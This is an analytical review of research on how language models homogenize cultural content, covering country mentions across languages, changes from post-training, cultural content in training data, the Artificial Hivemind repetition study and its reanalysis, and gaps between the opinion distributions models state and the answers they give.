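The models mentioned more countries in languages with more web text. The rank correlation between the number of countries mentioned and a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was 0.84. The researchers suggest that models default to local answers when they were trained on little text in a language. But someone who asks about food in Assamese probably wants an answer about Assam, whereas a question in English could come from almost anywhere. Local answers can therefore be a sensible guess, and the correlation alone doesn't show that too little data causes them.

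When the researchers excluded countries where the prompt's language is official, five of the eight models mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and the two countries tied in the other. (The paper's text says Japan led in six, apparently counting the tie.) Japan averaged 577 mentions per language, the United States 414, India 197 and China 170.

These averages exaggerate Japan's lead. Each country's average leaves out its own official languages, so English counts toward Japan's average but not the American one. English is also the language in which the models mentioned foreign countries most often. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan had 10,368 mentions and the United States 8,782, and each country led in 11 languages. The models mention Japan far more often than its population would suggest, but outside English they mention the United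 States almost as often. In a typical language, Japan comes up only about 5 or 6 times per 100 answers, because most answers are local.

### Before and after post-training

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked eight base models and their post-trained versions the English questions to find out where the concentration comes from. The table gives mentions per 1,320 questions. Normalized entropy is 1 when a model mentions all countries equally often.

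| Model | Japan: base → post-trained | United States: base → post-trained | Normalized entropy: base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 164 → 407 | 144 → 391 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 237 → 417 | 194 → 333 | 0.79 → 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 124 → 269 | 317 → 217 | 0.70 → 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 → 250 | 202 → 285 | 0.77 → 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 98 → 233 | 146 → 580 | 0.81 → 0.63 |
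| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 321 | 385 → 304 | 0.71 → 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 183 → 489 | 399 → 247 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 180 → 343 | 606 → 386 | 0.66 → 0.60 |

Post-training sharply increased mentions of Japan in all eight models. The researchers conclude that it did the same for the United States, but mentions of the United States fell in four of the models. Raw counts are hard to compare because base models failed to give a usable answer to 18 percent of the questions on average, compared with 1 percent for the post-trained models. Among mentions of the 12 countries that the paper reports, Japan's average share rose from 15 to 33 percent, while the American share rose only from 31 to 33 percent and India's fell from 15 to 9 percent.

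The paper also describes the result as homogenization that overrides a model's origin, but the figures for China count against this. Post-training raised mentions of China in all three Qwen models, which a Chinese company developed, and by almost tenfold in the smallest (from 32 to 310). In the other five models, mentions of China fell by more than half. Post-training evidently gave Qwen an emphasis on China that the other models lack, even though all the models moved toward Japan.

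Entropy is also a less clear guide here than the researchers suggest. It rose slightly in Gemma 2 9B, although they write that it fell in every model. Post-trained models mentioned an average of 149 countries at least once, compared with 116 before post-training. The researchers' description implies that they divided each model's entropy by the maximum possible for the number of countries it mentioned. If so, a model can score lower just because it mentioned some extra countries rarely. When the division is undone, Gemma 2 27B's entropy rises from 4.9 bits before post-training to 5.3 bits after, so its choice of countries became more varied overall. In the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, entropy falls with or without the division.

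The two kinds of model also received different prompts. A base model needs examples to follow, so its prompt included two sample questions with answers that each named a country. If the model repeated a country from the examples, the researchers counted it as no answer. Both the examples and this rule could make base models look more varied. But when the researchers gave the base-model prompt to post-trained OLMo models, Japan and the United States still stood out, so the prompt is probably not the main cause of the difference.

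The study includes several sizes of three model families but does not analyze the effect of size, and the table shows no consistent effect. Among post-trained models, combined mentions of Japan and the United States were slightly lower in the larger Llama than in the smaller one, and slightly higher in the larger Gemma. In Qwen they rose from 625 at 7 billion parameters to 736 at 32 billion, then stayed level. The change from base to post-trained model is usually much larger than any of these differences.

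### The stage where the concentration appears

Researchers can use OLMo models to examine what happens during post-training. Each table cell gives mentions of Japan, then of the United States, in answers to the same 1,320 questions.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 64, 97 | 130, 520 | 163, 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61, 216 | 361, 390 | 221, 368 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 35, 186 | 395, 212 | 478, 171 |
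| OLMo 3 7B Think | 35, 186 | 453, 213 | 386, 289 |

Most of the change happens during instruction tuning. Normalized entropy fell from 0.74–0.84 in the base models to 0.63–0.66, and later stages changed it much less. In those later stages, mentions of Japan rose in two of the models and fell in the other two. OLMo 3's increase in mentions of Japan is exaggerated because its base model gave no usable answer to 608 of the questions. Counting only usable answers, mentions of Japan still rose from 5 to 32 percent.

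The favored country also differs between versions. After instruction tuning, the smaller OLMo 2 mentioned the United States four times as often as Japan, while both OLMo 3 models mentioned Japan about twice as often as the United States. The same institute built all three models but used different training examples.

OLMo 3 Instruct was trained from the instruction-tuned Think model rather than directly from the base model, according to Karouzos and colleagues. The Think model had learned from reasoning examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Mentions of Japan rose from 35 in the base model to 453 after training on the reasoning examples, then fell to 395 after training on the more varied Instruct examples. The emphasis on Japan could have come from the models that wrote the reasoning examples. QwQ-32B is from Alibaba, whose Qwen2.5 32B mentioned Japan more than any other post-trained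 model in the comparison. Neither study tested this, but it would explain how one company's default could spread to another's models.

### Is there a Western default?

In most languages, the models mention local countries most often, and the most common alternative is as likely to be Japan as the United States. These results rule out the simplest version of a Western default, in which a model sets every answer in the United States or Europe unless the user asks otherwise.

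However, the country a model mentions does not show whose perspective the description reflects. A model could mention Japan because English-language writing uses it for striking examples, then describe the tea ceremony as an American travel guide would. Many post-trained models give survey answers that resemble those of Western populations, and such a model can still mention Japan more than any Western country.

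The default also depends on the subject. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 44 factual questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. The questions were in 12 languages and never named a place. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50 percent of responses. It would have appeared in 26 percent if models had chosen evenly among the countries where people speak the language, since some of those countries share the American answer. This 24-point excess was larger in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions.

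The most common problem, in 17.5 percent of responses, was a correct local answer with an unnecessary American one added. The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5 percent, so most of this excess did not come from ignorance of local facts. On this test, instruction tuning increased the bias toward American answers but also made the models treat countries that share a language more evenly.

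Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not compare the models' answers with those of people, who also favor some countries. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people and six models had to choose a successful country and write about it. Asian countries made up 47 percent of people's choices and between 57 and 100 percent of each model's, so the models exaggerated a preference that people already had. They also left out less common choices. Only one model ever chose an African country, while 8 percent of people did. The pattern did not hold for every task. When asked to name ten Olympic swimmers, people named more Asian swimmers than any model did.

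### How much of the training data is about culture

If the concentration starts with instruction tuning, the cause could be the examples that developers choose. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere's research lab used the company's Command A model to look for culture in 5.6 million samples of public training data. The model labeled each sample by subject, task, any country the text depends on and the kind of culture involved: knowledge, values, social behavior, stereotypes or a more general reference. Adding up the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees counts as a general reference, but a plain question about Mount Everest doesn't count as cultural.

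Three native speakers in each of six languages (with two written forms of Chinese) labeled 100 prompts as a check. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For the type of culture, Command A's agreement with the majority of annotators was only 0.27 in English and ranged from 0.11 to 0.61 overall. The annotators agreed with each other about as poorly. Agreement on whether a prompt depends on a particular place was much better, between 0.49 and 1.00. The labels are therefore too noisy for small differences, but the main differences are large:

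| Dataset | Use | Share labeled cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pre-training | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instruction tuning, written by volunteers in many countries | 68.0% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 23.9% |

Sahu and colleagues call the decline a "culture funnel" and attribute it largely to the growing share of mathematics, code and science. Mathematics makes up 42 percent of the Dolci sample and almost none of CulturaX. Judging by their figures for each subject, however, the change in subjects accounts for only about a quarter of the 53-point difference. If Dolci had the same mix of subjects as CulturaX but kept its own rate of cultural content within each subject, about 26 percent of it would be cultural. Most of the difference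 comes from lower rates of cultural content within subjects. For example, 88 percent of humanities texts in CulturaX are cultural, compared with 49 percent in Dolci.

Some of that remaining difference comes from the method. The researchers labeled whole documents in CulturaX but only the user's prompt in the post-training data, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival or a national dish than a one-line request. They also took the same number of documents from every language except English, which gives small languages far more weight than they have in actual pre-training. CulturaX also contains almost no code or mathematics, which developers usually include in pre-training. Real chatbot conversations may be a fairer standard for post-training data, and only 24 percent of those are cultural.

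Sahu and colleagues found that the cultural part of Dolci covers places more evenly than the cultural part of CulturaX does, though with far fewer examples and little from South America. They therefore measured a loss in the amount of cultural material, with no sign of a similar narrowing in the range of countries it covers.

### What happened when the labels went into training

The researchers then tested two remedies on Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 languages to make 3.1 million training examples. They first trained the finished model further on only the 15 percent of these examples labeled cultural. This barely changed its results on cultural tests but lowered its score in school mathematics by 5 points.

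The second remedy was to keep all the data and label its content. The researchers trained the base model on examples with the labels added to the end of each prompt and the start of each response. They randomly left out many of the labels so that the model would not depend on them. The table compares this model with one trained on the same examples without labels.

| Test | Without labels | Change with labels |
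|---|---|---|
| NormAd: is this behavior acceptable in a given country? | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD: everyday facts about different cultures | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| BBQ: avoiding social stereotypes | 41.3 | +6.0 |
| Global MMLU: general knowledge | 44.9 | +2.3 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 55.1 | 0.0 |

The 8-point gain appeared only when the model answered NormAd in several languages without reasoning first. In English, the gain was 2.8 points. When the model reasoned before answering, the labels lowered its score by 3.7 points in English and 3.9 across several languages. Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists the gains on NormAd, BBQ and general knowledge but omits these losses and the small drop on BLEnD.

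The labels described the subject, task and place as well as the culture, so the cultural part may not have caused the gains. The researchers ran each test once, on one size of model, so they can't tell whether a larger model would benefit as much. The experiment shows that labels can improve some cultural judgments. But none of the tests measured which countries the model mentions by default, so they can't show whether a lack of cultural data causes narrow defaults.

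### Selected examples or rewards

Data selection seems the more likely cause, because most of the concentration in the OLMo models appeared before any reward or preference training. The reward mathematics behind SimBench's trade-off therefore can't explain it directly. The same training method also gave different results with different data. Karouzos and colleagues found that retraining the Think model on OLMo 3 Instruct's examples restored a median of 40 percent of the variety it had lost during instruction tuning, although some of that recovery may come from the retraining itself rather than the examples.

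Instruction tuning could also work by strengthening preferences the base model already has, as it did with metaphors about time and rivers. That would fit OLMo 2 7B, whose base version already mentioned the United States most, but not OLMo 3. The base version of OLMo 3 mentioned the United States five times as often as Japan, while the tuned version mentioned Japan more often.

However, Japan is not obviously overrepresented in the data. India is the most common place in the cultural part of both CulturaX and Dolci, and Japan isn't among the top five places in CulturaX's English text. OLMo 3 Instruct was trained on Dolci data, yet it mentioned Japan four times as often as India. Counts of places, like the counts of city names in pre-training text, are at best a rough guide to what a model will say. The missing information may be in the responses, which Sahu and colleagues did not label, since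 prompts that name no country could still have answers set in Japan.

Those responses also make the two causes hard to separate. Models that had already had reward training, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote many of OLMo 3's examples. If reward training had narrowed the range of countries they mention, OLMo 3 would learn that narrower range from its instruction data, before its own reward training began. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model on the same prompts, changing only the countries in the responses, and to repeat this at several model sizes.

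## The Artificial Hivemind study and its reanalysis

Models also repeat themselves on requests that have nothing to do with countries. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied everyday requests, such as asking for a metaphor about time, a motto for a social media page or a tip for managing coworkers. They reported much repetition within individual models and much similarity between different models' answers. A September 2026 reanalysis disputes how much of this their evidence supports.

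They took 100 open-ended requests from a collection of 26,070 that users had sent to GPT-4 in English. More than 70 post-trained models wrote 50 responses to each one at a temperature of 1. To compare responses, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts about related things get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

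cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

For each model and request, the researchers averaged the similarity over all pairs of the 50 responses. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases for 25 models, mostly the largest or strongest of their families, and in 70 percent of cases across all the models in the appendix. Responses to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2.

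The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto, though they come from the same company.

### Repetition and model size

Jiang and colleagues did not analyze the effect of size, but a table in their appendix gives, for each model, the percentage of requests on which the average similarity between its responses to the same request exceeded 0.8.

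| Parameters | Qwen1.5 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 billion | 23 | 24 | 56 |
| 1.5–1.8 billion | 53 | 42 | 74 |
| 3–4 billion | 52 | 55 | 88 |
| 7–8 billion | 66 | 66 | 82 |
| 14 billion | 70 | 69 | 83 |
| 32 billion | 74 | 80 | 76 |
| 72 billion | 85 | 74 | – |
| 110 billion | 84 | – | – |

Larger models are usually more repetitive, but most of the increase comes at small sizes. Qwen3 becomes less repetitive above 4 billion parameters. Gemma 2's score rises from 65 percent at 2 billion parameters to 76 percent at 27 billion. Llama 3.1 scores 71 percent at 8 billion, 67 percent at 70 billion and 81 percent at 405 billion.

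The researchers did not score response quality. A very small model may drift off topic, which lowers its similarity score without making it more creative. Part of the early rise in similarity could therefore come from larger models staying on topic. All the models had also been post-trained, so the table can't show how size affects a base model.

Larger models also look more like other companies' models. Qwen2.5's average similarity to GPT-4o rises from 0.67 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 72 billion. But a model that repeats itself more can become more similar to every other model without changing its typical response. If all embeddings have length 1, then for any one request

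similarity between A and B ≈ c × √(s_A × s_B)

where s_A and s_B are each model's similarity to itself and c is the similarity between the two models' average responses. Llama 3.1 illustrates the difference. GPT-4o's similarity to itself is 0.882.

| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to itself | 0.807 | 0.823 | 0.857 |
| Similarity to GPT-4o | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.769 |
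| c, from the formula | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The larger Llama models are closer to GPT-4o almost entirely because they repeat themselves more, not because their typical responses move toward GPT-4o's. This calculation is rough, since the formula applies to each request separately and the table uses averages over all 100 requests. In the much smaller Llama 3.2 models, c does rise with size, from 0.86 at 1 billion parameters to 0.88 at 3 billion.

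### How similar are two different ideas?

In their reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to comparing these scores with the similarity of responses to different requests. Two relevant responses to the same request share a subject, a language and often a length, which makes them similar even if they express different ideas. A fairer comparison uses pairs of responses that answer the same request differently, such as one that calls time a river and another that calls it a thief.

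Jiang and colleagues shared the responses of 43 models for the reanalysis, and Schaeffer and colleagues sorted them by idea in two ways. For 50 requests, they used clustering algorithms on the responses' embeddings. For 15 requests, the language model Claude Fable 5 assigned one main idea to each of 100 responses per request. The last row of the table gives the original study's figures for min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety.

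| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, same model, any ideas (min-p) | – | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that two responses express the same idea. But pairs of responses from one model still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this remaining gap as real.

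The size of the gap is uncertain for two reasons. First, Jiang and colleagues describe the 61 percent as a share of pairs, but they used the same setup as in their main test, which counted requests by their average similarity. If they did so here too, the comparable figures for different ideas are 22 percent of requests with clustering and 7 percent with labels, and the gap is larger. Second, the pairs with different ideas seem to come mostly from different models. Two ideas from one model would share its style and probably score higher, which would make the gap smaller.

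The evidence for convergence between models is weaker. The lowest average similarity between two models, 0.71, is about the same as the median similarity between responses with different ideas. Two models with that score could be giving different ideas almost every time, although the two analyses used different sets of requests.

Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar responses to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 could come from one model. If the 25 models were indistinguishable, the 50 would amount to a random draw and would come from about 22 models. Eight lies between these values, but nobody has measured how many of 25 truly different writers would appear in such a set.

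Neither study compares models with people. If most people also call time a river, a model that does so is reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses to three prompts but suspected that AI had written most of the responses. Wang and colleagues found that models' answers vary less than people's, but they asked about identity and political issues.

### One dominant metaphor

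The best-known example in the Hivemind paper is a map of 25 models' metaphors about time. The paper's original version said the metaphors formed "just two primary clusters", one about a river and one about a weaver. The map reduces each response's embedding to two numbers, which discards most of the information. In the 43 models' responses, two such numbers capture only 18 or 19 percent of the variation, depending on the embedding model.

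Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, asking each model 50 times. Claude Fable 5 then listed what each response compares time to. The responses contain one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 new responses and 90.2 percent of 2,150 original ones. Weaving appeared in 13.6 percent of the new responses and 3.3 percent of the original ones, and it was not the second most common comparison in either set.

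Most of the rare metaphors come from responses that list several options, and only five of the 15 newer models wrote such lists. Of the 37 metaphors in the new responses, 26 appear only in these lists. Of the 617 responses that give a single metaphor, 85 percent use a river, 5 percent a thief and 4 percent a weaver. The models therefore look more repetitive on this request than they did in the original description, which reported two clusters rather than one dominant metaphor.

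But time is an extreme case. The researchers tested 11 other topics and had Claude Fable 5 label a sample of the responses by their main idea. The most common idea accounted for 68 percent of responses about time, 42 percent about travel and 23 percent about nature. Only responses about change were more concentrated than those about time.

The newer models are about as repetitive as the older ones by the original measure. Across the 12 topics, responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. Fortier and colleagues' experiment with Llama suggests that the preference for rivers may start before post-training.

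### Changing the prompt or the training

Jiang and colleagues originally concluded from the min-p result that developers need to preserve variety during training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other methods. They also point out that human ratings collected by min-p's developers show no gain in variety. The Hivemind study also did not test any change to training, although Karouzos and colleagues have since recovered some variety by retraining a model on more varied examples.

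The reanalysis then tested five new prompts on the same 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. With that prompt, the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a set of responses varies in, rose from 9.3 to 19.2 within a model and from 13.8 to 44.8 for all models together.

It is less clear that the prompts produced more ideas. Among responses that Claude Fable 5 could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 to 34 percent under the poet prompt. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The share of responses Claude Fable 5 could not classify also about doubled, and those responses might contain many new ideas or just unusual wording. The researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

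The prompts also did little to make the models' responses differ more from each other. The spread of the models' average responses changed by between −12 and +4 percent, depending on the prompt, although two other measures showed these averages varying in somewhat more directions. A user can get several different metaphors from one model by rewording the request, but the same rewording may not make two models' answers differ more from each other.

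The current version of the Hivemind paper words all three disputed points more cautiously but leaves the measurements unchanged. The map's caption now describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", though the main text still mentions two visual clusters. The paper now says that responses to different requests are "not a matched baseline". It also calls sampling methods an important part of the solution, with training as another part.

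Jiang and colleagues do not identify what causes the repetition, but another of their experiments suggests that reward training contributes. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with scores from reward models, which developers use to score responses during training. The scores and human ratings were less correlated among responses of similar quality. If a reward model prefers one of two metaphors that people like equally, the formula behind SimBench's trade-off implies that training will concentrate a model's answers on that metaphor. However, correlations tend to fall when ratings cover a narrower range, so the result may not reflect a particular failure of reward models.

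### Shared meaning and different form

Embedding similarity can also miss differences that readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three people rate each of 90 pairs of responses separately for similarity of meaning and similarity of form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the meaning ratings. Its correlation with the form ratings was 0.14, too low to distinguish from zero. A method that matches individual sentences correlated more strongly with the meaning ratings, at 0.61.

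Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. They used 279 requests from the same collection as Jiang and colleagues, with 30 responses per model. For each measure, they calculated the average difference D between responses from one model, from different models and from random pairs, then combined the three:

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

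N is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs.

| What the measure compares | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Matching sentences | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
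| Opening phrases | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

The researchers conclude that models "say similar things in different words". The table supports this, with two reservations. First, the random pairs mostly answer different requests, so N has the weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized and exaggerates agreement on measures that depend on the subject. Second, a single model also changes its wording from one answer to the next, as the high within-model figure for shared phrases shows. The models differ most clearly in how they present their answers. For headings and opening phrases, the difference between models is about five times the difference within a single model.

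Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five families of open models. Differences among a model's own responses fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, so newer models repeat themselves more. Differences between models rose on 14 of 21. The largest increase, 169 percent, was in how responses end, but models became more alike in their use of lists.

Whether the content converged depends on the measure. The embedding difference between models fell by 10 percent. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) also used embeddings and found that variety fell over three years of releases, both on the Hivemind requests and on a test of finding unusual uses for ordinary objects. But the difference in matching sentences rose by 9.6 percent in the newer models that Qiu and colleagues tested, and that measure agreed better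 with readers. Model size and architecture also changed between releases, so neither trend is evidence about scaling.

Post-training can bring two models closer on all of these measures of meaning. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 after each stage. The embedding difference between them fell from 0.252 after instruction tuning to 0.172 after preference training with DPO and 0.164 at the end. The sentence and phrase measures fell too, while differences in headings and in opening and closing phrases grew. Both models come from the Allen Institute, so similar training data could explain part of the convergence, and models from different companies might converge less.

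### English requests and cultural variety

These studies measure repetition by one model and convergence between models, not closeness to a particular culture or disagreement within one. Embedding similarity does not show which culture the responses resemble, so two descriptions of breakfast can score 0.8 whether both mention pancakes or both mention rice porridge. The requests are all in English and rarely name a place, and none of the studies compares the responses with what people in different countries would write.

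Jiang and colleagues call "time is a river" a Western-centric metaphor but did not test this claim. Schaeffer and colleagues trace it to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. But in the *Analects*, Confucius stands beside a stream and remarks that everything passes away like this, day and night. The metaphor may dominate because many cultures share it. Jiang and colleagues expect similar repetition in other languages, but they tested only English.

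The requests also can't show whether a model is steerable, since a model with a fixed default may still follow a prompt that names a culture. To test steerability, researchers could make the same requests in several languages, with and without naming a culture, and collect responses from people from that culture. The collection already includes a request to describe a girl wandering around Vietnam. Comparing the details that models repeat with those that Vietnamese writers choose would reveal more about culture than collecting more metaphors about time.

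One experiment does connect English writing with culture, because its writers came from two countries. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favorite food, festival and public figure, and to email their boss asking for leave. About half of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions raised the average similarity between Indian and American texts from 0.48 to 0.54. They moved Indians' writing toward Americans' unaided style more than the reverse (by 0.22 and 0.12 standard deviations). They also lowered a classifier's accuracy at identifying the writer's country from 90.6 to 83.5 percent. These effects are modest, and the tests for the similarity scores treat thousands of pairs of texts from 118 people as independent, which overstates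 the certainty of those results. The suggestions had little effect on which festival Indians chose. Christmas was always the first suggestion, but only 5 of 36 Indians who saw suggestions wrote about it, compared with 3 of 24 who didn't. The larger change was in how Indians described their own festivals. Accounts of Diwali written without suggestions often mentioned worship and other religious details, while those written with suggestions tended to describe sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

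## Opinion distributions that models know but do not produce

When a model gives nearly the same answer for every simulated Nigerian, it may not have learned that Nigerians disagree, or it may have learned this but not reflect it in its answers. If models can learn more than their answers show, a larger model could learn more about each country while its answers become narrower. In 2024, Meister and colleagues found a gap between what models had learned and what they produced by asking them for the same opinions in three ways.

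### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

They tested five post-trained models on 100 questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA, and a new set in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. The prompt named a group, such as Republicans or people in a particular country. Some prompts also gave the group's real answer shares for five similar questions. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' answers and people's answers.

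| Model | Stated shares | 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |

Every model did best when it stated the shares. All three sets of token probabilities did worse than giving every option an equal share, which requires no knowledge of people and would have scored 0.363.

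The more capable models also had larger gaps between the opinion shares they stated and the answers they produced. GPT-4 stated the share of people choosing each answer more accurately than GPT-3.5, but its token probabilities were further from people's answers. Opus was also better than the cheaper Haiku at stating these shares and worse at producing answers that matched them. The developers have not disclosed these models' sizes, so this is not a scaling experiment. Still, two researchers could compare the same pair of models and reach opposite conclusions about whether capability helps, depending on which of the two tasks they measured.

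Part of the gap in the middle column may come from sampling only 30 answers, which produces an average error of 0.115. If that error combined with the error in GPT-4's stated shares as independent errors do, 30 random draws from those shares would score about 0.26. Sampling error would then account for roughly half of GPT-4's gap and nearly all of GPT-3.5's, but only about a quarter of Opus's.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the target distribution in the prompt, so the task requires no knowledge of people. When told to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When the odds were reversed, it switched to B. It could identify which answer should be more common, but could not vary its answers to match the odds. Across five such tasks, the shares it stated missed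 the target by 0.03, while the shares in its sampled answers missed by at least 0.43, regardless of how the instructions were worded.

They traced much of this failure to post-training. In an OLMo 2 model, the distance from the target rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 in the final model. But on SimBench, where models state percentages, preference training raised the larger OLMo 2 models' scores. The same kind of training can therefore make a model better at describing a distribution and worse at sampling from one.

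A further experiment changed only the model's weights. The researchers took the difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version and added a fraction α of it to the base model:

weights = base weights + α × (tuned weights − base weights)

For Qwen2.5, the distance from the target was 0.198 at α = 0, 0.459 at α = 1 and 0.519 at α = 1.25, a setting that goes beyond the released model. More training alone doesn't increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on far more code, but without instruction tuning, sampled slightly better than the original base model.

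The same failure appears in surveys. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 American personas and 100 OpinionQA questions. The distance between the combined answers and people's answers was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model directly stated the overall share for each answer. In a test that repeated each persona-question pair 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time for 57 percent of pairs. Shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls reduced the distance by 21 percent. But this relies on the instability that Khan and colleagues criticized, so the added variety comes from the prompt and not from an estimate of how much people disagree.

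*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models also stated distributions of human behavior more accurately than they sampled from them. Models trained on people's choices tended to do the reverse. Centaur ranked second at sampling and last at stating distributions, so a model that can't state a distribution may still produce it.

Models also don't fully know how groups answer. In Meister and colleagues' study, even the most accurate shares that models stated were more than 0.2 away from people's answers. Giving models a group's real answers to similar questions generally helped, which suggests that they lacked information about the group. On the two American datasets, GPT-4's stated shares were 0.204 away, only moderately closer than crowd workers' guesses about other groups, which were 0.250 away.

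### Which distribution describes the model?

If a model states one distribution of opinions but answers according to another, researchers have to decide which to score. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, argue that the shares a model states measure what it knows, while its token probabilities show what it would answer. They compared the two in three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, prompted to answer World Values Survey questions as people from 66 countries and regions.

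The answer shares a model stated and its token probabilities had different top answers on 37 percent of questions. A model can therefore score well for a country by stating a distribution whose top answer it would not give itself. Stated shares matched people's answers better overall, scoring 0.875 on the OpinionQA scale for Qwen2.5 72B, compared with 0.765 for its token probabilities. But their top answers were about equally close to people's top answers, at 0.809 for stated shares and 0.799 for token probabilities. Stated shares did better mostly because of how widely they spread the answers.

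When models state what share of people would give each answer, they spread the shares slightly too widely. Average entropy, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.77 for people's answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated shares and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities. Spreading the shares widely can make a model appear to understand a country it knows little about. When the prompt named no country, OLMo 3.1's stated shares were closer to people's answers in Mongolia than in any other country but one, although it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly, so a cautious guess matched them well.

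Knowledge and behavior are not fully separate here, because stating percentages is also model behavior, in response to a different question. When the stated shares are nearly equal, a small change can reverse the order of the top two options, so the 37 percent includes some trivial disagreements.

Liu and colleagues propose mixing the distribution a model states with its token probabilities. If the stated distribution over three options is 40, 35 and 25 percent and the token probabilities are 10, 90 and 0 percent, giving the token probabilities a weight of 0.1 produces 37, 40.5 and 22.5 percent. This keeps most of the stated spread but puts the model's actual answer first. Across six models, mixing raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6 to 95.6 percent, but it also increased the distance from people's answers from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture is therefore suitable for auditing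 a product but not for predicting survey results.

Another option is to correct the model's shares using real survey data. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fitted a regression that converts a model's share for an option into a predicted human share. Scores rose by an average of 16.3 points out of 100, and one to ten example distributions could be enough. But on the World Values Survey, with no group named, nine of 15 combinations of model and method ended with the same score, 80.3, probably because the regression predicted nearly the same shares whatever the model's shares were. In those cases, the gain came from flattening the answers and is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

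### Adding cultural features inside the network

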